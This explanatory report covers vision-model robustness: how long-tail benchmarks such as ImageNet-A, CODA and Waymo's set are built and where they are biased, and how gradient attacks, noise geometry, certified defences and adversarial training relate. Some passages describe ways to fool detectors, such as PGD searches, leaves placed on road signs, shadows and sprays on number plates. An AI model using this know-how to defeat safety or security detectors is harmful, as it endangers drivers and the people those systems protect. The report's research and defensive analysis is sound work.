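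Filtering also biases the test against the model used for it. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of photographs wrong and share half of their errors. If researchers keep only the photographs the first model gets wrong, it scores zero and the second scores 50 per cent. Filtering with the second model reverses the scores, though the two are equally accurate on the full set.

### How much of the difficulty is background

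In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that many objects in ImageNet-A are small, or appear in cluttered or unusual surroundings. Several of the stingrays, for example, are out of the water. A ResNeXt-50 network identified one stingray as a volcano with 88 per cent confidence. The researchers used heat maps to see which parts of 100 randomly chosen photographs most influenced the network. In about 70 per cent of the photographs it got wrong, those parts did not overlap the object.

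Li and colleagues then asked ten volunteers to crop the photographs to the labelled objects. The accuracy of the original ResNet-50 rose from zero to 25.17 per cent. Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger once software resizes the crop to the network's usual input size. When the researchers kept the objects at roughly their original size, accuracy was 16.94 per cent, so removing the background accounted for about 17 points of the gain and enlarging the object for about eight.

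Because the images were selected to give this ResNet-50 a score of zero, changing them could only raise its score. Testing EfficientNet-B7 is fairer because this stronger network played no part in the filtering. Cropping the images raised the accuracy of its best version from 44.73 to 59.63 per cent, so the background matters, but many objects remained hard to recognise without it.

People still did much better on the hard cases. The researchers made a set of 3,286 closely cropped images that ResNet-50 continued to get wrong. Two trained volunteers identified 79.5 and 76.7 per cent of a sample, while the best network managed 49.57 per cent on the full set. (These volunteers had passed a qualifying test that two others failed, so they were better than average.)

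Some of the photographs are hard to classify partly because the object is small, and increasing the resolution helps. In 868 of the photographs, the object's longer side was between a sixteenth and an eighth of the input's width. Doubling the resolution of the cropped objects raised ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 7.60 to 27.53 per cent. A distant pistol in security camera footage presents the same problem, and a sharper camera or software that zooms in on likely objects may help more than a better classifier.

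The volunteers also removed 127 images that showed objects from several classes or that they could not recognise even when told the label. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. PEcore G misclassifies about 555 of the 7,500 images, so faulty images could account for a noticeable share of its errors.

### Old blind spots and new ones

ImageNet-A is a sample of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. A newer model's score on it shows how many of those errors the newer model avoids, but gives little information about errors that ResNet-50 did not make.

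Suppose the old model gets 10 per cent of all photographs wrong. A new model gets 2 per cent wrong, made up of 0.8 per cent that the old model also got wrong and 1.2 per cent that the old model got right. The new model scores 92 per cent on a test made from the old model's errors, but that test omits 60 per cent of the photographs the new model gets wrong. Researchers would have to repeat the search with the new model to find them.

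New tests continue to reveal weaknesses in current models. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6 per cent of the standard puzzles but 80.6 per cent of an out-of-distribution set. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 71.3 to 48.7 per cent. None of the models had trained specifically on either set, so the second may just be harder. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, also finds that accuracy varies widely between types of task. Puzzles are a poor substitute for rare photographs, but these results are a reason not to treat a score of 92.6 per cent on ImageNet-A as a sign that vision is nearly solved.

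### Unexpected objects on the road

Driving benchmarks are closer to how detectors are used in practice, because a car that misses an object may hit it. They focus on the long tail, the many kinds of situations that are individually rare but not rare as a group.

The earliest of these benchmarks were small or artificial. Lost and Found contains small obstacles in staged scenes. Fishyscapes adds pictures of objects from the web to ordinary street scenes. Pasting in objects is easy, but a model may learn to detect the edges of the pasted picture instead of the obstacle. Another early set avoided this problem by using real scenes, but had only 60 of them.

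Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, a different group from the one that studied backgrounds, searched three existing collections of driving data from Germany, Singapore and China. They wanted objects that a car might hit and that were either outside the usual classes, such as a dog or a pushchair, or unusual examples of a common class. The Chinese collection alone had a million scenes, so they wrote software to narrow the search:

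1. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, locates solid objects near the car.
2. A second program removes anything that belongs to the background, such as buildings and trees.
3. An existing object detector removes the ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians that it recognises.
4. People examine what is left.

The software discarded about 90 per cent of the scenes, and the reviewers kept 1,057, or roughly one in a thousand of the original set. With cases from the other two collections, CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment.

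CODA's main measure is average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over stricter and looser rules for how closely its box must fit the object. The best detector scored 12.8 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent on the ordinary driving data it was trained for. Even when a loose fit was allowed, no detector found much more than a quarter of the objects. These results date from 2022 and cover detectors older than the models that now do well on ImageNet-A, so they don't show how current systems would perform.

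The third step gave CODA a weakness similar to ImageNet-A's. Removing whatever one detector recognised made the set harder for similar detectors, and the best detector did worse on the Chinese scenes (10.2 per cent) than on CODA as a whole. The first step also limits the set, because the software deletes lidar readings at ground level and ignores objects that are very small or far away, so it can miss flat debris and distant hazards.

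CODA also doesn't penalise false alarms. It has labels only for the unusual objects, so counting every extra box as an error would penalise a detector for correctly boxing an ordinary car. The scoring therefore ignores extra boxes, which favours detectors that draw more of them. The RetinaNet network found more of the unusual objects than a rival, but it drew about 86 boxes per image compared with the rival's 21. When both were limited to ten boxes, their scores were almost the same.

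The search software detected strange objects better than the neural networks did. It found 44.9 per cent of the large unusual objects in 309 German scenes that had been chosen without it, compared with 8.3 per cent for a standard camera-based detector and 21.8 per cent for the better of two methods designed for anomalies. Lidar can detect a solid obstacle without being trained to recognise what it is.

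### Waymo's long-tail test

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, released a larger set of rare situations. It found them by searching its driving records with hand-written rules and a language model (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, or about 0.03 per cent of the original driving.

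The published set has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, in eleven categories. One category covers debris and other hazards on the road, including animals, furniture, broken glass and flooding. Others cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and cyclists who lose control.

The test scores what a car plans to do, not what it detects. For one critical moment in each segment, human raters grade three possible paths for the next five seconds. A path starts with ten points and loses two for each serious fault, such as a near miss or a late reaction, and one for each minor fault, such as needless braking. A model then proposes its own path. If this stays close enough to a graded path, it receives that path's grade. Otherwise its score is

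grade × 0.1^(m − 1),

where m is the distance from the graded path divided by the allowed distance. Xu and colleagues calculate this separately for sideways and forward distance and use the larger m. Three seconds ahead, a fast-moving car may be up to one metre to the side. A car 1.2 metres to the side of a path with a grade of 10 would score 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The calculation takes the best result from the three paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

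The winner of Waymo's 2025 competition, *Poutine* (2025), scored 7.99 on the hidden test. By October 2026 the best published score was 8.135, from Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). Their system uses a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and adjusts how strongly that reasoning affects the plan. Ten earlier methods they list scored between 7.84 and 8.079.

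These scores are closer to the practical maximum than they look. *Poutine* reports that the paths the cars actually took score 8.13. That figure apparently comes from the validation set, which seems slightly easier than the hidden test, since an early version of Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation set and 7.91 on the test. Even so, the leading systems now score about as well as the recorded drives.

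However, the measure penalizes disasters only lightly. A plan that turns right when every graded path turns left gets a 4, and so does one that drives into a wall. A system could average 8.135 by scoring about 8 every time, or by scoring 9 in 83 per cent of cases and 4 in the other 17 per cent, but the second system would be far more worrying.

The test also doesn't simulate what happens when a car follows the plans. Seo and Joa tried a version of their system in a simulator that does. This version completed 262 of 300 ten-second scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 252 for the unadjusted model. It caused seven collisions, compared with 13. Each scene was attempted once, so such small differences could partly be luck, but 38 failures in 300 scenes are less reassuring than a score near the level of the recorded drives.

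### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

A detector's overall failure rate depends on how often each kind of situation occurs and how often the detector fails in it:

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation).

A long-tail benchmark can help estimate the second probability but usually not the first, because its makers collect rare cases on purpose. In ImageNet-A, the cap of 15 examples makes a confusion that occurs constantly look much like one that occurs a few times in a million. Waymo's overall score weights its eleven categories equally, however common each is on the road.

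Suppose long-tail miles make up 0.03 per cent of a car's driving, in line with Waymo's figures, and the car mishandles 10 per cent of them. It then has a long-tail failure about once every 33,000 miles. If it also mishandles one ordinary mile in 20,000, most of its failures come from ordinary driving, which the benchmark leaves out. Improving its long-tail score would help, but less than fixing the ordinary errors.

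The collection may also lack the worst cases. Waymo's search rules relied on labels produced by its own software. If that software failed to detect an object, the rules may have missed the scene, though a separate search with Google's Gemini model could have recovered some of those scenes.

Most of these tests also provide little information about false alarms, the kind of error that occurred at Thule, in the Soviet bunker and in Baltimore County. Every image in ImageNet-A contains an object from a known class, and CODA ignores extra detections. ImageNet-O comes closest, because it measures how confidently a classifier assigns unfamiliar objects to the classes it was trained on. Measuring how often false alarms occur requires long, unselected recordings in which the target is absent. Such recordings make up most of what the makers of long-tail benchmarks discard.

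## How an attacker finds an error, and how noise is related

Building ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models misclassify, took about a thousand downloads for every photograph kept. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead calculate how to change almost any photograph so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers disagree about whether these calculated errors are the mistakes a model already makes on noisy pictures, found more efficiently, or a separate weakness that ordinary testing misses.

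### Searching with the gradient

Developers train a model using a loss, L, a number that is high when the model's output for an input x is far from the correct label y. Training changes the model's internal values to lower the loss. An attacker leaves those values alone and changes the input to raise it. Gilmer and colleagues write the standard attack as

δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ < ε.

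In words, the attacker wants the change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible without exceeding the budget ε.

There are far too many possible changes to try them all. The attacker instead computes the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The usual search repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the current image.
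2. Change the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change exceeds ε, pull the image back within the budget.

Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD. A quicker version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step.

A simple detector shows why the search works so well. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a gun if the total is above a threshold. For one image of a gun, the total is 0.5 above the threshold. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, a common limit, lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by 0.96, and the detector misses the gun. If each value instead moved up or down by the same amount at random,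 most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically shift by 0.017. The attacker's changes shift the total about 55 times as far as the random ones. That ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image.

An attacker who can't see a model's internals can't compute its gradient, but cruder searches can also succeed. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that its developers had hardened against small changes. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and tried again if the model still classified it correctly. The median number of attempts needed to cause an error was six.

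A search that finds no errors is weak evidence of safety. Finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Researchers therefore rely on approximate searches, which can get stuck. By 2018, stronger searches had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their developers had reported. A search may have missed errors if a defence appears to do better against an attacker who knows more, since that attacker could ignore the extra knowledge.

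### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues asked whether it is surprising that errors lie so close to clean images, given how often models fail on noisy ones. They used Gaussian noise, which looks like the grain in a photo taken in poor light. It adds a separate random number to every pixel value, and the standard deviation σ sets the typical size of those numbers.

Take an image x₀ that the model classifies correctly, and suppose that the boundary of the error set E is flat and lies at distance d. Noise moves the image in a random direction, but only movement straight towards the boundary brings it closer to an error. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the movement towards the boundary is itself a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The noisy image is an error if this number exceeds d. The error rate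 in noise, μ, is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

In their example, σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the original image. A noisy copy is typically at a distance of about σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. With three values this is 0.17, less than the distance to the error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the error.

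Lowering the error rate pushes the boundary back very slowly. For σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

A model that fails ten million times less often in noise is only 2.6 times harder to attack, measured by the distance to its nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much heavier noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A change of that size can be almost invisible in a large photograph.

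### When the boundary is not flat

The boundaries of real networks curve. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error sets of any shape, but it measures distance from the noisy copies of an image instead of from the clean original. Let q be the distribution of noisy copies, let μ be the share of them in E, and let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If μ is less than one half, then

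ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Among all error sets that contain a given share of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary keeps the other copies as far from error as possible. Any other shape leaves them at least as close. The fuller form of the theorem gives the share of noisy copies within any distance r of an error:

P(d(x, E) ≤ r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1 per cent, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6 per cent are within 0.5.

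The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the clean image. Suppose a model with 3,072-value inputs fails only on the 1 per cent of noisy copies with the largest total noise. Half of the copies are then within about 0.17 of an error, but the clean image is about 5.7 away from one. It takes experiments to find out whether real networks behave like this.

Ford and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error was close to what the flat-boundary formula predicts. In a second experiment, they ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already near the maximum that the theorem allows. Errors can therefore be moved much further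 from those noisy images only if the networks fail less often in noise.

One of their examples also shows how the formula can mislead. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at 0.25, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But a search for any error found one that the noise had not revealed. It was at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance, and the network's answer there was "indri", a kind of lemur.

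The hardened digit reader is a clearer exception. It resists small changes, but in heavy noise it was 78.2 per cent accurate, while an ordinary model was 96.9 per cent accurate. It appears to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. A developer could therefore improve a detector's score against one kind of attack while making it less accurate in noise.

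### When noise finds nothing

Failures in noise are good evidence of nearby errors, but a noise test can easily miss such errors. Many ImageNet networks take images with 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels, with three colours each). Suppose the error boundary is flat and 0.12 away from an image, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to each value. The noisy copies are typically 7.8 away from the image, and the error rate is Φ(−6), or about one in a billion. A tester who tried a million copies would have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no failures, even though there is an error about 65 times closer to the image than those copies are.

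Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a general version of this result. If the boundary is flat and at distance ε, and a tester picks points at random from a ball of radius δ around the image, the chance that any one point is an error is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a fixed ratio of ε to δ, this bound shrinks exponentially as the number of values n grows. With the figures above, it allows at most one failure in about 130 million draws.

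They then tested real networks. For each image on which a gradient-based attack could fool the network, they found the smallest change in the attack's direction that caused an error, then tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times that size. The CIFAR-10 and road-sign figures are medians over many networks, each trained to tell two classes apart.

| Test images | Accuracy | Defeated by the attack | Of these, random changes up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
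|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German road signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

Random changes twice as large as the attack almost never caused an error, even in 2,000 attempts. Changes ten times as large as the attack often did on the smaller images, far more often than the theorem predicts. For CIFAR-10, the theorem allows about one failure in ten million draws at that size, so 2,000 draws should have exposed almost none of the vulnerable images, but they exposed 41 per cent. The boundaries may curve, or the attack may have missed closer errors because it searched along only one direction. Either way, a tester can learn more by using larger noise, although this helped much less on the large ImageNet pictures.

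Sutton and colleagues also show that the gap between typical images and the boundary hides these errors. In a model problem with no gap, random changes cause errors at a steady rate regardless of the number of dimensions. With even a small gap, the rate falls towards zero as dimensions increase. Engineers want such a gap because it protects against small disturbances, but it also makes a vulnerable detector look safe in random tests.

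These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, since both follow from the same geometry. If random noise causes errors, a tester should expect an attacker to find others that require smaller changes to the image. But a test in which noise causes no errors reveals little about whether an attacker could find one, especially if the images are large and the noise is mild.

### Ordinary mistakes look different

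Noise is still an artificial test, and adversarial errors are less closely linked to mistakes on clean images than to mistakes on noisy ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared adversarial errors with mistakes on clean images, using a network that had to decide whether a computer-drawn curve crossed itself. A program drew each curve from a set of numbers, so it could also work out the correct answer and estimate how much the curve would have to change before that answer changed, a measure of difficulty that photographs don't offer.

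After training on 66 million drawings, the network classified 98.75 per cent of new ones correctly. It made most of its mistakes on hard cases, such as curves that only just crossed. About 53 per cent of the misclassified drawings were very close to the point where the correct answer changes, compared with 6 per cent of all drawings.

Kindermans and Staats then attacked the drawings with pixel changes that were very hard to see, and accuracy fell to 12.86 per cent. The attack worked on almost any drawing, including curves with a large and obvious loop, so the errors were not concentrated among the hard cases.

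An attack on the numbers used to draw each curve, which kept every altered image a properly drawn curve, lowered accuracy only to 94.8 per cent. The remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves. This suggests that the pixel attack succeeded by producing images that the drawing program would never make. Training on noisy drawings supported that explanation. It raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult curves.

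Testing on clean data would therefore have given almost no warning of the attack. The same may be true of photographs, but the evidence is less direct because nobody can list all the images a camera might produce. The experiment had far more training data, and far more accurate labels, than most detectors have. Even with these advantages, noise training helped somewhat less when the researchers doubled the resolution and scaled up the attack to match.

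### Superposition as a possible cause

Geometry shows that a sensitive direction can exist, but it doesn't explain why a network would learn one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks learn sensitive directions because of how they store information. A network often has to represent more features, such as edges, textures and parts of objects, than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in its internal space and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

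Because of this overlap, one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features each overlap by 0.1 with the feature for "pistol", and the network ignores any pistol signal below 0.2. In an ordinary picture, one of the 50 might be fully active and add 0.1 to the pistol signal, which the network would ignore. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, and the network responds as though it had detected part of a pistol. Random changes to the 50 features would mostly cancel out, as they did in the simple detector above.

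Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attack reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly and see whether robustness changed. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from a limited number of features.

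In the last stage of ResNet-18, images altered by a PGD attack activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. This fits the superposition theory, but images from the one-step attack activated only 128. One-step attacks are weaker, which may explain the difference, but the result could also mean that adversarial errors have other causes. Superposition plausibly contributes to these errors, but there is still little evidence that it is the main cause in real networks.

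### Why a strange scene is different from noise

The formula for noise doesn't apply to most natural artifacts because they aren't random in the same way. In the example with 150,528 values, noise with a total size of 7.8 typically moves the image only about 0.02 towards or away from the boundary. The rest of the movement has no effect on the answer. A thin haze that brightens every value by 0.02 also produces a total change of 7.8, but in a fixed direction rather than a random one. If only about 1.5 per cent of that change is towards the boundary, the image crosses it. Whether this happens depends on how the network uses brightness, which a test with random noise does not measure.

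Ford and colleagues' results show that the difference matters in practice. Training an ImageNet network on noisy images raised its accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent, but lowered its accuracy in simulated fog from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent. The trained network classified 57 per cent of images correctly under the heaviest noise, but only 10 per cent after those noisy images were JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the changes made by compression, and no attacker was involved.

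Natural changes and random noise also affect attacked images differently. Sutton and colleagues note earlier experiments showing that ordinary changes in the surroundings can make an attack fail. Their own results imply that adding random noise will very rarely restore the right answer.

The formula applies even less to a very strange scene. Its derivation starts with an image that the detector classifies correctly and assumes that noise doesn't change the correct label. A stop sign printed on a shirt is not a noisy copy of a roadside stop sign, and the moon's echoes were not noisy copies of an empty radar screen. A failure on the shirt therefore doesn't provide an error rate for the formula, and a detector that passes a noise test may still fail on the shirt.

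### Attackers who alter nothing

An attacker doesn't need to calculate anything if the detector already makes mistakes on natural inputs. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out how much damage the test set attack could do. Suppose a classifier gets 2 per cent of ordinary images wrong, and an attacker may submit 10,000. The attacker needs about 50 attempts on average to find a mistake and can then submit the same image for the rest. The error rate over all 10,000 submissions is

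(10,000 − 50) / 10,000 = 99.5 per cent.

A more accurate classifier only delays a successful attack. To keep the error rate under attack to 5 per cent, the classifier would have to make no more than about one mistake in 10,000 ordinary images, and even then a longer attack would eventually succeed. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it generally fails to reduce mistakes on unaltered images. Goodfellow suggested that models should keep changing while in use, so that an attacker could not exploit the same mistake indefinitely. He proposed this as a direction for research and acknowledged that updating a deployed model can also ruin it.

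How dangerous an attack is depends on what the attacker risks with each attempt. In one example, people trying to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risk arrest whenever they fail, so a low error rate may deter them. If they can buy the same system and test it at home, they can arrive with a method they know works. Someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts can also try as often as they like, and may not care which of many damaging images gets through. Attackers might also be able to buy a commercial weapon detector and test it privately.

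People with no special expertise can find such errors. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some users staged their pictures, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Others photographed everyday things, such as a granola bar or a traffic cone.

Attackers can also exploit conditions that would cause errors anyway. An intruder who notices that low sun blinds a camera every evening can wait for the glare. Attackers can also create such conditions themselves. For example, Gilmer and colleagues mention clear sprays meant to make a number plate overexposed in photographs. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) describes attacks that use cast shadows to make vision systems misclassify objects. These attacks need one strong light source, and the attacker can't directly choose which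 wrong answer the system gives. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) describes placing leaves on road signs, with the size, colour and angle of the leaf chosen to cause an error. The attacker can then claim that the leaf fell there naturally.

If an attacker places a leaf on a sign to cause a misclassification, a camera records the same image as it would if the leaf had landed there by chance. The attack differs from an accident only in that someone chose the leaf's position, so investigators would need evidence beyond the single image to tell them apart, such as similar leaves repeatedly appearing in the same position on other signs.

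## Adversarial defences tested on natural inputs

The two main defences against attackers' small, calculated changes are training a model on attacked images and building a classifier whose answer provably stays the same within a certain distance of each image. Both assume a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget, and most natural artifacts far exceed it. A defence might still help with natural artifacts by changing which features the model uses. Researchers have tested whether this happens with unusual photographs, bad weather, video and misleading backgrounds, and the results depend on the kind of change and on how the developer uses the attacked images.

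### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every example. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write this as a minimum with a maximum inside it:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ].

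The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If ε is zero, the attacker can change nothing and the formula becomes ordinary training. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a neural network, so developers alternate between its two halves:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), using the model's current weights.
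3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Move to the next batch and attack the updated model.

Each training step changes the model's weights, so developers have to keep computing new attacks. With ten attack steps per batch, training needs roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

The simple detector from the gradient example illustrates this effect. It had 3,072 weights of 0.01, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could lower its total by 0.96 and hide a gun that scored 0.5 above the threshold. A detector that reached the same score using only 100 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.05, would lose 0.16 and still detect the gun. Adversarial training favours the second detector, even if the first is slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

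### A guarantee inside a small ball

Adversarial training guarantees nothing, because a stronger search may find errors that the training attack missed. Certified defences come with a proof instead. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies receive that answer, no change smaller than

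R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and 97.7 per cent of the copies in agreement, R is about 1.

This is the formula that linked noise errors to the distance of a flat boundary, with the error rate equal to 1 − p. For a single network it was only an estimate, since real boundaries curve. For a vote over noisy copies it is a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case: no other shape lets an attacker change the vote with a smaller move. (In practice p comes from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty.)

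The guarantee covers few of the changes that occur in real images. Brightening every one of an image's 150,528 values by 0.1, as a passing cloud might, moves the image about 39 units (0.1 × √150,528). A certificate of radius 1 doesn't even cover brightening the whole image by one step on the usual 255-step scale (1.5 units) or turning a single pixel from black to white (1.7 units). To reach a radius of 39 with the same share of votes, a developer would need noise with σ of about 19.5. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would leave nothing of the picture visible.

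The certificate provides no information about changes outside the radius. Such changes do not necessarily cause errors, and most networks still classify images correctly when a cloud passes. Even within the radius, the certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct, only that it is stable. If a smoothed gun detector mistakes a crisp packet for a pistol, that wrong answer may also be certified as stable.

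### Two ways to score a defence

Defences are hard to test on natural images because hardened models usually do worse on ordinary images too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) addressed this with two measures in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They write acc₁ for accuracy on a standard test and acc₂ for accuracy on a shifted one.

Effective robustness compares a model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

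ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically reach. The researchers estimated β by fitting a line through the results of models with no special defence, after rescaling both axes.

Relative robustness compares a defended model f′ with the model f it came from:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A defence can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness. For example, a network might score 76 per cent on the standard test and 60 per cent on the shifted one, then 62 and 50 after hardening. If ordinary networks that score 62 per cent on the standard test usually score 44 on the shifted one, the hardened network has an effective robustness of +6 points and a relative robustness of −10. It loses less accuracy under the shift than an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy, but it is less accurate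 on both tests than it was before hardening. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for both measures to be positive.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluates 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including altered images and seven kinds of natural shift. One natural shift came from ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure with new photographs. The paper measures effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's accuracy on the original test set predicts. Effective robustness to PGD attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05), although a positive correlation would be expected if resisting attacks helped models handle such shifts. For artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24.

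Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it was unreliable. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.2. These models are old, but the finding fits later results, in which models trained on huge collections from the web succeeded on ImageNet-A.

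Adversarial training also did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-A, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 scored 1.68 per cent with it and 2.17 per cent without it. This is weak evidence of harm, since the difference is about 37 of the 7,500 images and both scores are close to the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing. The result does rule out a large benefit for that network.

### The exception for video frames

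Hardened models did have an advantage on video. Taori and colleagues used two sets of short clips in which neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person. They scored each model on one central frame per clip, then on the frame within ten of it where the model did worst. The hardened models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

These clips are a natural test that closely resembles an attack. Each frame differs only slightly from its neighbours, and scoring a model on its worst frame is like letting an attacker choose among small changes. As this similarity would suggest, training against small changes helped on these clips.

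But relative robustness was negative. On the worst frames, hardened versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.7 points less accurate on YTBB-Robust. The hardened versions' answers changed less from frame to frame, but their accuracy was lower to begin with. A security camera's operator might value steadier answers, since flickering ones can trigger brief false alarms. The operator could probably get the same benefit more easily by averaging an ordinary detector's scores over several frames.

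### Gains in noise, losses in fog

Artificial corruptions show more clearly where adversarial training helps and where it hurts. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why adversarial training improves networks' accuracy on images with noise and most kinds of blur but reduces it on images with fog or low contrast. On small CIFAR-10 photographs with the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent.

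Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above a dark road, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as fur or grain. Random noise adds far more fine detail than natural photographs contain, and blur removes it. Depending on broad patterns would help only if those patterns are intact, and fog and contrast changes mostly affect them.

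To test this, the researchers added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with the same ℓ2 norm. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The hardened network resisted high-frequency waves much better but did worse than the ordinary one at the very lowest frequencies. When they added random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the hardened one.

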